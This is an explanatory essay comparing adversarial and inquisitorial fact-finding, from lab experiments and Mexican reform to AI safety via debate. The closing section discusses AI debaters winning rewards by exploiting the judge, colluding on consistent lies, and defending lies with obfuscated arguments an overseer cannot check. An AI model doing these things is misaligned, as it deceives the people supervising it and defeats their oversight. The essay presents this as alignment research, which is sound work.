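Lind and colleagues asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in a case about a tavern fight. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor, and Adams had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether Adams had acted in self-defence. The students had five chances to buy facts from the experimenter, and each fact cost more points than the last. They believed the points they kept would affect their pay. Afterwards they chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

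Half the students were advocates, whose pay depended partly on winning the verdict for one of the two men. The other half were in effect neutral investigators, who were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible" and whose pay did not depend on the verdict. Every student knew which kind of lawyer was on the other side. The experimenters controlled whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of the facts a student bought favoured his side, though for some of the investigators the "side" was only a label.

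| Share of facts favouring the student's side | Facts an advocate bought | Facts an investigator bought |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Advocates searched harder than investigators only when the facts were against them (first row), and this is the only statistically significant difference. When the facts were balanced or favourable, advocates were no more diligent, and if anything they stopped sooner. Lind and colleagues' explanation is that an investigator could stop once he had a settled opinion of the case, while an advocate with a bad case had to keep buying facts until he had enough favourable ones to argue with.

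Advocacy changed how the searching was divided between the two sides more than it changed the total amount. In an uneven case, the advocate with the weak side bought 27.5 facts on average and the advocate with the strong side bought 17.0, for a total of 44.5. Two investigators in an uneven case bought a total of 42.5. In a balanced case, the advocates bought slightly fewer facts than the investigators.

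The investigators bought about 22 facts each, which is hard to reconcile with the theory. Each fact cost them points and could not earn them anything, so an investigator who cared only about money would have bought none. The result suggests that a sense of duty can replace a good deal of pay, although students who have just been told to help a judge, with the experimenter nearby, may be more conscientious than an employee in the third year of a field study.

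However, the experiment did not test Dewatripont and Tirole's central claim. In their model, an investigator neglects one side because his pay depends on the decision and conflicting findings cancel out. The pay of Lind's investigators did not depend on the decision. Every purchase also produced a fact, so an investigator who reported nothing could not claim to have searched.

### What reached the judge

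Advocates passed on almost nothing that hurt their clients, while investigators passed on nearly the same mixture they had found. Lind and colleagues then paired the students and looked at everything a judge would have received from each pair. The first number in each cell of this table is the percentage of facts favouring one party. In the middle column, that party has an advocate and the other has an investigator.

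| Facts found | From two investigators | From an advocate and an investigator | From two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

Two advocates therefore gave the judge a less representative picture whenever the facts favored one side, and the distortion always helped the side with the weaker case. She received between 18 and 20 different facts under every arrangement, with no reliable difference among them, so the advocates did not make up for the distortion by telling her more.

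The cause was unequal searching, since the two advocates' suppression of unfavourable facts roughly cancelled out. An advocate with the weak case who bought 27.5 facts would find about 7 in his favour, while his opponent, who bought 17, would find about 13 supporting the other side. If each showed only those, the judge would see a 35–65 split, almost exactly what the experiment produced. If they had bought equal numbers, she would have seen a 25–75 split.

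Froeb and Kobayashi argue that a naive juror reaches the right answer when both sides select their evidence. In the earlier example, the juror is right because both sides search equally. The manufacturer runs twelve tests to get its nine good results, and the beekeepers run twelve to get their three. But in the laboratory the weaker side searched about 60 percent more, so a naive juror would have overrated its case. Froeb and colleagues predict a bias in the same direction for a different reason, which is that the side with the less likely interpretation has more room to exaggerate.

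Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this help for the underdog. The facts found first may be unrepresentative, and two advocates would reduce that error, while two investigators would pass it on to the judge. But chance alone is unlikely to produce such a lopsided start. If a case is balanced and someone draws 20 facts at random, the probability that five or fewer favour a given side is only about 2 percent. The correction is more useful where the first search was slanted, as when the police have looked only for signs of guilt. Lind and colleagues acknowledge that if the evidence is lopsided because one side is right, the same process makes that side's case look weaker than it is.

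In the middle column, a regulator sends her own investigator and also hears from the manufacturer's lawyer. The evidence leans towards the manufacturer by roughly 10 points whatever the facts are. Lind and colleagues compare this arrangement with German criminal trials, where the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor is less so. They think it suits a legal system meant to give defendants a constant advantage.

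These results come from small groups, with five to ten pairs in each arrangement. The researchers formed the pairs afterwards because some students had faced a fictitious opponent. The study stopped once the lawyers had chosen their facts, so it measured what the judge would have seen, not how well she would have decided.

According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), Thibaut and Walker concluded from their experimental programme as a whole that adversarial procedure was better at establishing the facts and combating bias. The 1973 study poorly supports the claim about facts, since the advocates brought out no more facts and presented a less accurate selection. By 1978 Thibaut and Walker were recommending inquisitorial procedure for disputes about truth.

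### What the participants thought fair

Their 1975 book *Procedural Justice* compares how well the procedures work with how well people think they work, and Diamond and Zeisel, in *Book Review*, call it "a bold attempt". The findings on perceptions favour adversarial procedure more clearly than those on facts. Crombag reports that experimental subjects who could choose always preferred it, whatever they were used to in their own countries. (The earlier work with Dutch participants that Sevier cites points the other way.)

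The law students in the 1973 study judged only how fairly the other lawyer had behaved, not whether the procedure found the truth. Investigators thought an advocate less fair than another investigator, except when the facts supported the advocate's side. Advocates, by contrast, minded a partisan opponent only when the facts supported the opponent's side.

### Facts that only one side knows

In the tavern case, anyone could buy any fact. In many disputes, though, one party already knows the decisive fact and would rather keep it quiet, so whether it comes out depends on somebody asking the right question. Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) studied this situation in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* by comparing a procedure that the parties control with one that the judge controls. They measured how often hidden facts came out and how accurate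 the decisions were.

Which procedure did better depended on what Block and colleagues call the information structure. The inquisitorial procedure did better with *private* information, where one party knows the hidden fact and the opponent knows nothing about it. The adversarial procedure did better with *correlated* information, where the opponent knows something connected with the hidden fact.

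A patient under anaesthetic does not know what went wrong during the operation, so the surgeon's knowledge is private. Divorcing spouses usually know something about each other's money. A wife may know from the bank's letters that her husband has a second account without knowing what is in it.

An invented example with the pesticide shows why this should matter. Suppose the manufacturer knows something damaging about one of ten subjects, such as dust from treated seed or residues in puddles. It won't volunteer the fact but will answer truthfully if asked about that subject. The hearing has time for six questions. In the inquisitorial version, the regulator asks all six. In the adversarial version, each side asks three, and the manufacturer uses its three on harmless subjects.

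| What the beekeepers know | Chance that the fact comes out if the parties ask | Chance if the regulator asks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 60% |
| It is one of five subjects | 60% | 60% |
| It is one of three subjects | 100% | 60% |

With private information, the beekeepers guess as blindly as the regulator does and have fewer guesses, because someone who wants to avoid the subject controls half of the hearing. A good clue more than makes up for this because it tells the beekeepers where to aim, while the regulator still has to guess. The beekeepers also have a stake in pressing on when an answer is evasive, whereas a judge with other cases waiting may let it pass. The middle row shows that some correlation is not enough, since the clue has to be good enough to outweigh the loss of control over the hearing.

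In this example the regulator could do just as well by first asking the beekeepers what they suspect. Getting their clue would take one question and leave her five for three subjects. A judge who takes leads from the parties and then does the questioning herself would therefore lose little under either information structure, if the parties trust her to follow up on them.

The finding also suggests that adversarial procedure should gain more than inquisitorial procedure from a rule that makes each side hand over its documents before trial. Such a rule turns private information into correlated information, because it gives each side some evidence of what its opponent knows. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's condition that competition protects a naive judge only if the party harmed by a mistake has the means to expose it.

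The findings of Block and colleagues fit Shin's theory less well. In his model, the adversarial procedure gains most when one side knows much more than the other. That is close to the private structure, in which they found the inquisitorial procedure more efficient. The two results could be compatible if a judge does not know which party has something to hide, or if real people do not read silence as Shin's arbitrator does.

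### Judges who split the difference

In *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, Block and Parker (2004) examined whether people in adversarial and inquisitorial procedures respond differently when the decisive facts never come out. Shin predicts that they should, because only an adversarial judge has a reason to hold silence against the better-informed side.

Block and Parker found that decision makers in the adversarial procedure had a stronger tendency to divide the amount at stake equally than those in the inquisitorial one. Neither group reasoned the way Shin described.

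That habit can eliminate the adversarial procedure's whole advantage. In the earlier compensation example, the arbitrator did better than with an investigator by awarding about $36,600 when neither side produced the document. If the arbitrator instead awards $50,000, half of the maximum, in those cases, the claimant hides the document when it shows less than that, and the defendant hides it when it shows more. The average squared error is then exactly the same as with the investigator.

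An equal split is sensible when the judge believes that both sides are equally well informed. It may also appeal as a compromise between two people who have each made a case, whereas a neutral investigator who has found nothing gives the judge no competing claims to compromise between. Whatever the reason, the result suggests that courts would have to teach Shin's mechanism through explicit rules on the burden of proof rather than rely on judges to apply it by instinct.

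### Competing experts and sums

People who infer too little from silence may still learn from what the two sides say. *Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) tested this with 324 students at a large American public university. The students answered two-choice math problems from a college entrance test, with a minute for each. They won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank.

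A control group worked alone. In the other groups, the experimenter picked two students before each problem to act as experts, showed them the correct answer, and let them recommend either answer to the rest. One expert won 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who answered incorrectly. The other had the opposite stakes. Listeners knew that the two experts had opposite stakes but not which expert had which. There were usually 11 listeners, so an expert could win or lose $5.50 on a single problem.

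In some groups Boudreau and McCubbins also fined experts for lying, or checked their statements and quietly replaced false ones with the correct answer. In others, the two experts exchanged up to three rounds of reasons, and the listeners read the transcript. This table gives the estimated effects on the experts' honesty, compared with competition alone, and on the listeners, compared with students who worked by themselves. "Unclear" marks effects that could be due to chance.

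| Condition | Experts telling the truth | Right answers | Earnings per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition alone | – | +14 points (unclear) | +6 cents (unclear) |
| $15 fine for lying | +44 points | +56 points | +29 cents |
| $1 fine for lying | +41 points | +51 points | +23 cents |
| All statements checked | +22 points (unclear) | +54 points | +24 cents |
| Half of statements checked | +5 points (unclear) | +23 points | +1 cent (unclear) |
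| Half checked, $1 fine if caught | +41 points | +46 points | +19 cents |
| Exchange of reasons | −11 points (unclear) | +44 points | +13 cents |

Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that competition by itself helps people make better decisions, contrary to the usual prediction that listeners should ignore two opposed speakers who can lie without penalty. The evidence is weak. The effect on right answers is statistically significant in one of their analyses but not in another, and the effect on earnings is not significant. All the benefit came from problems on which both experts told the truth. Listeners assumed, almost always correctly, that two experts who agreed must be right, and their chance of a right answer rose by 37 percentage points. When the experts contradicted each other, listeners earned no more than students who worked alone.

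An expert who gained from wrong answers had no good reason to agree with his opponent. The benefit of competition therefore came from cases in which such an expert agreed by mistake. Experienced experts, such as professional witnesses, would presumably make that mistake less often.

Fines worked much better, and small ones did nearly as well as large ones. This is hard to explain by money alone. An expert gained a dollar by misleading a listener who would otherwise have been right, because he won 50 cents instead of losing 50. A $1 fine should therefore not have stopped an expert who expected to mislead two such listeners. The fine may have reminded the experts that lying was wrong, or they may not have done the calculation. Either way, the result is encouraging for models like Emons and Fluet's, in which testimony becomes informative as soon as misreporting costs something.

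Random checks without a fine were a poor substitute and did not make the experts more honest. Listeners gave more right answers but hardly earned more, which suggests that the checks made them confident enough to attempt problems they would otherwise have left blank, many of which they got wrong. Adding a $1 fine for experts caught lying solved most of the problem.

The condition in which experts exchanged reasons is the most like a trial. The expert who wanted right answers always told the truth and his opponent always lied, so every listener heard contradictory answers. Listeners still did far better than people working alone or those who heard only bare recommendations, perhaps because people who cannot solve a problem can sometimes see which of two solutions has a mistake in it. Charging experts a dollar each time they gave reasons made little difference.

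Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for testing opposed experts, because listeners can check a step in a calculation, which jurors cannot do with a witness's account of a private conversation. No group heard only one expert or a neutral expert, so the experiment cannot show that two opposed experts are better than either. Some listeners also answered wrongly even when the experimenter had guaranteed that both statements were true. Students who had behaved oddly later said that they had been bored, had made a mistake, or had wanted to see what would happen.

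The subjects' entrance test scores in mathematics ranged from the 27th percentile to the maximum, so some may have gained more than others from competing testimony. A follow-up, *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins 2009), finds that such testimony alone does not bring less able people up to the level of more able ones.

### Expecting the evidence to persuade

How people search for evidence and whether they reveal it both depend on how they expect others to react. The adviser in Che and Kartik's model searches hard because he is confident that good evidence will persuade the decision maker. Kartik and colleagues proved that when people disagree and reason by Bayes' rule, each should expect evidence to move the other towards their own view, and more accurate evidence to move the other further.

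Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested this on about 600 Americans recruited online. The participants first estimated the probability that a factual statement was true, for example that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails. About 200 of them then learned what probability a group of earlier participants had given, and that each member of that group had received a hint with a known accuracy of either 65 or 90 percent. Without seeing the hints, these participants predicted the group's average belief after receiving them. Everyone received $3 or $4, and one participant in five had a chance of another $10, under payment rules that rewarded honest predictions.

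As the theory predicts, people who agreed with the group expected the hints to make little difference to its average belief, and people who disagreed expected the group to move towards their own opinion. But those who disagreed hardly expected it to move further when the hints were more accurate.

In theory, a hint's accuracy should greatly affect how persuasive people expect it to be. In the earlier example, Anne puts the chance that the pesticide is safe at 80 percent and Bob puts it at 40 percent. If Bob receives a hint that is right 65 percent of the time, Anne should expect his belief to rise on average to about 43 percent. If the hint is right 90 percent of the time, she should expect it to rise to about 65 percent, an increase roughly seven times as large.

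Agranov and Detkova trace the weak response mainly to how participants imagined other people's reasoning. Participants expected others to hold rather similar beliefs after seeing a hint, however accurate it was. A smaller part came from how participants judged which hints were likely to appear. They should have based that judgment only on their own opinion, but they also partly used the other person's.

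If advocates think the same way, disagreement will motivate them to look for evidence, but not for good evidence. A beekeeper who is sure that the pesticide kills bees would pay for a quick survey of dead hives rather than a careful trial costing ten times as much, because he would expect the regulator to respond about equally to both. The regulator would then have to ask for quality explicitly, for instance by announcing what kind of trial would change her mind. However, the participants in this experiment had nothing to gain from changing anyone's opinion, and they were predicting strangers' beliefs about trivia and politics. A lawyer who has appeared before the same judge for years may have a better idea of what persuades her.

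## Evidence from practising experts and real courts

Practising lawyers, experts and police officers may behave differently from students in a laboratory because they have professional habits and careers. Their cases are also harder to learn from because nobody has recorded the right answers.

### Why comparing countries says little about accuracy

Comparing countries with different procedures is an unreliable way to learn whose courts make fewer mistakes. Researchers can count only the convictions that later turned out to be wrong, or the judgments that a higher court reversed. These counts depend on how hard somebody looked for mistakes, so a country that never reopens a case has no known wrongful convictions, even if its courts make many.

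Settlement distorts the comparison too. Suppose two countries have equally good judges and 1,000 similar disputes each. The judges would err in 2 percent of the 900 disputes where the facts are clear and 30 percent of the 100 where they are murky. If every dispute in one country goes to judgment, its courts get 4.8 percent wrong. If the parties in the other country settle all the clear disputes and half the murky ones, its courts get 30 percent of the remaining 50 wrong. Guilty pleas cause a similar problem in criminal cases, since an innocent defendant who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence is never counted as a mistaken verdict.

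Even if we knew the true error rates, we could not tell which feature of a legal system caused them. German judges question witnesses themselves, but German civil courts also have no juries, make the loser pay the winner's costs, and require much less disclosure before trial than American ones.

### The argument over German civil procedure

In 1985 the law professor John Langbein argued that American civil courts should become more like German ones. According to Bryan (2003), in *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*, Langbein's main reason was that the German judge's control over fact-finding protects it from the lawyers' tactics. The judge decides the order of the evidence, examines the witnesses and appoints the experts. Langbein called Wigmore's praise of cross-examination "nothing more than an article of faith", and he thought that courts come to distrust expertise in general when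 the parties hire and prepare the experts.

Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988 that Langbein had too little data for his conclusions. They objected that a German court finds at most a "formal truth", because it depends on the parties for its facts. They also doubted that a judge could know at the start which issues would decide a case, and feared that a judge who led the inquiry would prejudge it. German judges dictate the record of testimony, and Allen's group cited a study to show that a judge may distort what a witness says or steer the witness towards the judge's own view of the case. Bohlander's *The German Advantage Revisited* (1998) sets out both positions and compares them with his own experience as a German judge.

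Bohlander agrees with Allen about who supplies the facts. He writes that a judge almost never starts "digging" on her own, and that if she did, she might face a motion to disqualify her for bias. The burden of proof determines what she examines. In his example, a driver sues over a damaged Mercedes and names witnesses to the accident, but offers no evidence of what the repairs cost. If the other side disputes the amount, the court dismisses the claim without hearing anyone. Bohlander also admits that judges often polish a witness's words. The parties have a right to hear the record and suggest corrections, but they usually waive it.

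Bohlander's account of the lawyers matters more for the economic argument. Appeal courts now expect judges to warn lawyers about gaps in their case and more or less tell them how to fill those gaps. In one case, the appeal court reversed the judgment because the judge should have questioned a witness again, more thoroughly, after he said he knew nothing about the matter. Lawyers have learned to wait for the court to say what it needs. Bohlander had never seen a lawyer search for evidence the client did not already know about.

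That fits the theoretical worry that parties search less when the court helps them. But it is one judge's experience, and he sat in Meiningen, in the former East Germany, where the West German code had applied for less than a decade. He also makes an exception for large firms with trained litigation departments.

Neither Langbein nor Allen could show how often courts in either country got the facts right. Much of the later debate was about whether one country can borrow another's procedure. In *Cultural Chauvinism in Comparative Law*, Langbein (1997) rejected the argument that American culture rules out such borrowing, and Bryan agrees with him. Cavallini and Cirillo consider neither system superior, because each reflects its country's history, institutions and substantive law.

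### Experts who think they have a side

Langbein's claim that experts lean towards the party that hires them is easier to test, because researchers don't need to know the truth. They can give the same file to experts on opposite sides, and if the two groups differ systematically, the difference must come from the side they are on.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, had 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists score the same four offenders from genuine case records. The experts had attended a two-day workshop on tests for evaluating sexually violent offenders, and in return they agreed to do some paid consulting, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others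 for the defence.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with half the time if there were no gap.

The experts used two instruments. The Static-99R relies mostly on recorded facts, such as the offender's age and previous convictions. The PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy, requires more judgment, such as whether the offender feels remorse. The association's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports that the bias was much greater on the PCL-R. A court could therefore reduce the bias by asking for measures that leave less to judgment, though these may miss things that matter.

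The experts need not have been lying. Murrie told UVA Health, in *Bias in the Courtroom*, that clinicians were failing to show the objectivity "we're all aspiring to". Sincere bias is a problem for the models of falsification cost, because an expert who believes his score incurs no such cost. The fines that kept Boudreau and McCubbins's student experts honest would not affect him either.

A judge who averages the two experts' scores removes the bias only if the experts lean equally far in opposite directions. Suppose an unbiased expert would give an offender 24 points out of 40 on the psychopathy checklist. If the prosecution's expert says 28 and the defence's says 20, the average is correct. If the defence's expert says 23 instead, the average is 25.5, which is 1.5 points too high. The remaining error is half the difference between the sizes of the two biases. Averaging also doesn't help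 a defendant who cannot afford an expert.

The experiment can't show whether the two biases are equal, because it compared the two groups only with each other and had no third group who thought they were working for the court. A judge also couldn't safely correct each side's score by a standard amount, as Emons and Fluet's arbiter can, because the size of the bias varies with the expert and the instrument, and the correction would penalise an impartial expert.

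The gap may be wider in real cases. Here the researchers assigned each expert to a side, while real lawyers choose their experts and can drop one whose opinion doesn't help. Real experts may also want the same lawyers to hire them again.

German courts try to avoid the problem by appointing the expert themselves, often from lists supplied by chambers of commerce and other organisations. An expert who turns out to be partial can lose his fee. Bohlander thinks this makes bias less likely. He adds that many experts depend on court work for a substantial part of their income, which gives them a strong reason to do it well. That dependence also gives them a reason to please the judge. Allen and his co-authors feared that such experts would become "secret judges". Bohlander replies that he never felt he was giving away his power to decide, and that a judge who finds a report unconvincing can have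 it redone or appoint someone else.

### Torture before and after reform in Mexico

Comparing a country's courts before and after a change in procedure works better than comparing two countries, especially if some districts change before others. Argentina began a wave of reform in Latin America in 1991, and more than a dozen countries have since replaced inquisitorial criminal procedure with more adversarial forms. Mexico's Congress approved its reform in 2008, but most states put it into effect only between 2014 and 2016.

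Magaloni and Rodriguez (2020), in *Institutionalized Police Brutality*, used the staggered dates to estimate the new procedure's effect on torture. Under the old procedure, the case rested on a written file, and courts had long accepted confessions despite signs that the police had beaten the suspect. Under the new procedure, a judge reviews the legality of each arrest, the parties argue at oral hearings, and a confession counts only if the suspect made it with his lawyer present.

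The data come from a 2016 government survey of 58,127 prisoners, who reported how the authorities had treated them after their arrest. Magaloni and Rodriguez compared the change in reported abuse in districts that had adopted the reform with the change over the same period in districts that had not yet adopted it. This method, difference-in-differences, removes permanent differences between districts and trends that affect the whole country. It assumes that without the reform, abuse would have followed the same path in both groups.

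| Reported abuse | Arrested before the reform | Arrested after it | Estimated effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, such as electric shocks or suffocation | 56.3% | 37.5% | −5.0 points |
| Beatings | 67.6% | 47.7% | −6.7 points |
| Threats | 65.0% | 47.7% | −6.6 points |

The estimated effects are about a third of the raw declines or less. Abuse was already falling across the country, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have greatly overstated the reform's effect. When Magaloni and Rodriguez repeated the analysis with false reform dates two, three or four years earlier, they found no effect, which supports their method. They also found that joint operations by soldiers and police against drug gangs had increased torture by nearly 10 points. Someone comparing Mexico with a more peaceful country could easily have attributed that increase to legal procedure.

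The survey is limited because it covers only people in prison. If judges began to release suspects whom the police had tortured, those suspects would be missing from the survey, and reported torture would fall even if the police tortured just as many people. Magaloni and Rodriguez did find that changes in the mix of crimes and police forces explained little of the decline.

The results are also less relevant to the economic models than the labels suggest. The main investigator under Mexico's old procedure was a prosecutor who wanted a conviction, so the reform did not replace a neutral investigator with two advocates. It also introduced several safeguards at once, and an inquisitorial court could also refuse confessions made without a lawyer. Above all, the study measures abuse, not accuracy. Less torture probably means fewer false confessions, but the survey doesn't show how many prisoners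 were guilty.

### Planted evidence

Magaloni and Salmón (2026), in *Fabricated justice*, give a reason not to assume that verdicts became more accurate. They used a second prison survey, from 2021, with about 60,000 respondents, and again found that the reform reduced torture, in this survey by 8.5 percentage points. But the share of convicted prisoners who said the evidence against them included drugs or weapons rose by 3 points, from 17 percent to about 20.

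Magaloni and Salmón attribute the increase to planted evidence. The survey can't distinguish drugs that police planted from drugs they found, so this interpretation rests largely on interviews with police and 18 months of fieldwork in the Mexico City prosecutor's office. One officer explained the change by saying, "Before, we pressured the person. Now we pressure the paperwork." At one agency, the same woman posed as the victim in several robberies under different names. Police officers brought another agency a bag of marijuana with "police" and a price written on it, and the prosecutor gave them hand sanitiser to rub out the writing before anyone photographed it.

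The fieldwork shows convincingly that the practice existed, but the statistical evidence on how much the reform increased it is weaker. The main estimates exclude Mexico City because it introduced the reform by type of crime instead of by district. When Magaloni and Salmón moved the reform date back by 24 months as a check, torture appeared to fall by 4 points. This result is statistically significant, although their text says it is not, so some of the decline may have begun before the reform. Their regression also shows drug trafficking convictions rising by 2 points, but one passage in the article describes this as a fall.

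The prosecutors' incentives resemble a decision-based reward. One agency's monthly evaluation favoured more indictments and fewer rejected arrests, and prosecutors who turned down high-profile cases risked demotion. Unlike the advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the Mexican authorities could forge evidence with as little as a knife from a hardware store. The reform made coerced confessions harder to use, and the police turned to a kind of false evidence that was still easy to produce. One agency also adapted when judges became more lenient about drug dealing, fabricating more robberies instead.

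Studies of other Latican American reforms also measure outcomes other than accuracy, such as arrests, police killings and crime rates. Magaloni and Rodriguez cite work by Dorothy Kronick and David Hausman, who found that reform reduced arrests in Colombia and Venezuela and increased killings outside the law in Venezuela. Magaloni and Salmón cite a 2024 study by Rebecca Hanson and Kronick, in which Venezuelan police killed suspects they could no longer prosecute legally. Several other studies look at crime rates. Fewer arrests could mean that the police were sparing innocent people or letting guilty ones go, and a rise in crime would not show whether the courts had convicted the wrong people.

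## The case for having AI systems argue against each other

The regulator in the pesticide example cannot watch her investigator work, but she can recognise proof. People who supervise advanced AI systems may be unable to do either. Developers often train a model by showing its answers to human raters and adjusting the model to give more of the answers they like. If the raters can't tell a true answer from a false one that sounds right, this teaches the model to give answers that sound right, whether or not they are true. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed an adversarial procedure instead.

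Two models each answer the same question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing. The developers reward the winner and penalize the loser by the same amount, adjust both models, and repeat this with many questions. Users can then ask a trained model for an answer without holding a debate.

In one of the paper's examples, two models debate where a user should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. Bali sounds better until the first model points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge still knows little about either place, but she can decide whether the user could get a passport in time.

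Unlike lawyers, the models choose which answer to argue for, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hope each will learn to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. In experiments, though, researchers usually assign one model the wrong answer to see whether the judge notices.

### No neutral investigator to hire

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers who used one neutral model to investigate and report, instead of opposing debaters, would have to reward that model for seeking the truth, which is the problem they are trying to solve. A human investigator may already have a conscience and professional pride when hired. The law students who played neutral investigators in North Carolina searched even though they only lost points by doing so. Developers have to train such traits into a model, and they face the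 same difficulty in checking whether they have succeeded.

The premise is weaker where someone can check the evidence mechanically. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof, developers can give a single model an evidence-based reward for producing it. Michael and colleagues also compare debate with a single consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time, which they describe as a worst case. An ordinary assistant may be right much more often.

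*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) offers another way to work without a second model. The user checks details of the model's answer, using checks that have a known chance of exposing a false claim. Suppose a model says that a conference schedule meets all 100 of its requirements, but the schedule breaks one. A user who checks one requirement at random has a 1 percent chance of finding the conflict, and would have to check 95 different ones for a 95 percent chance. An opponent that has found the conflict could send her straight to it. An opponent therefore saves the user the most work when there are many things to check and few mistakes, provided it can find the mistakes.

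### Rewarding a model for winning

An AI debater's reward is decision-based because its score depends only on the verdict. Dewatripont and Tirole wrote about people who work for wages, so applying their argument to AI training is an inference, and only part of the argument seems to apply.

The argument about conflicting findings should carry over to AI training, because it depends on how the reward varies with the model's behaviour, not on money. If developers rewarded a single model only when its report changed the judge's decision, two findings that cancelled out would earn it nothing, and training would discourage the second search. The argument about rent does not carry over, because a reward in training is a number that developers can triple without spending more. But tripling it would not make the benefit of a second search easier to learn. In the earlier example, a second search raised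 the neutral investigator's chance of a reward by only 8 percentage points, while searching raised an advocate's by 24. A training process would probably need many more attempts to detect the smaller difference.

Debate also avoids a weakness of the hired advocates, who gained nothing by forcing a draw. The judge of a debate has to name a winner, so a debater that can answer its opponent's best point may turn a likely loss into an even chance, which makes its incentives closer to those of the beekeeper who hates the pesticide.

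Training also differs from wages in that an employee can work out in advance what will pay, whereas a model learns mainly from strategies it happens to try. Irving and colleagues worry that training could go round in circles. Both models could learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies, because there are none to expose, until one starts lying and wins for a while. Rewarding both models for honesty wouldn't solve this, because developers have no independent measure of honesty and the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. Training by debate has some early support. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that it makes models less likely to win rewards by exploiting the judge.

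### Why a lie should be hard to defend

The proposal depends most on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a method for counting prime numbers, which can also be used to count dead beehives. Suppose 300 of 1,024 hives near sprayed fields have died, and two models, Alice and Bob, have accurate records of every hive. Alice says that 301 have died, and Bob disputes it. Alice must then give a figure for each half of the hives. The two figures have to add up to 301, so at least one is wrong, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after ten rounds only one hive is in dispute. The judge inspects it and catches a lie about 1,024 hives with ten additions and one inspection. If Alice had told the truth throughout, Bob could only have led the judge to a hive that Alice had described correctly.

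The debaters must be able to show the judge evidence they cannot fake, which is hard evidence in the sense used for the economic models. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin.

They prove a general version of the result for a judge who can do only quick calculations. On her own, she can answer questions she can work out quickly. With one model proposing solutions, she can also answer those whose solutions she can check quickly. With two perfect debaters, she can answer any question in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomical amount of time.

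The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect to decide correctly. Suppose Alice writes out a calculation of about a million simple steps and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step he means, and three more for its result and its two inputs. If the calculation were twice as long, she would need one more bit. The paper shows that the amount the judge must read grows only logarithmically for every question debate can settle efficiently.

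These theorems assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the mistake. Whether lies are harder to defend in a real debate depends on the debaters, the judge and the subject. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate's design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

### Arguments too tangled to refute

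Bob could catch Alice's lie about the hives because he always knew which half was wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described debates in which the honest side couldn't locate the error. When people debated tricky physics questions, a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, although neither could say where. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

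For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing what divides it. Suppose Alice says that such a number is prime, and splits this into two claims, that it has no divisor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows from the test that one of these is false. But to keep picking the false claim as Alice splits the range again each round, he would have to find a divisor, which may take a computer longer than anyone can wait. Alice's argument took her almost no effort. Bob could show the judge the quick test in this case, but in other cases he may have no such shortcut.

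If the judge treats Bob's failure to find the mistake as a concession, Alice wins with a lie. If the judge sides with Bob whenever he objects to a long argument, she will also reject long arguments that are correct. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscation to be a significant problem in their debates, but those were about short stories, where a debater can quote the decisive passage.

### Writing everything out

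One remedy is to require Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can then win with little more work than the task itself requires, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, Bob reads the argument and names one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step, so the number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument.

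Human judgments vary from person to person, so a second version works with probabilities. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know from published studies whether caffeine helps college students learn, and has told the models to exclude any study with a clear methodological flaw. The debate over each study goes as follows:

1. Alice states the probability that a human rater would find a clear flaw, for example three quarters.
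2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number without seeing the other's. The two numbers together determine whether the study counts as flawed, in such a way that it does so three quarters of the time and neither model can rig the result.
3. Bob either lets this stand or disputes Alice's probability.
4. If he disputes it, the debate stops and human raters assess the study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise Bob wins.

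If Bob never objects, the judge accepts Alice's final answer.

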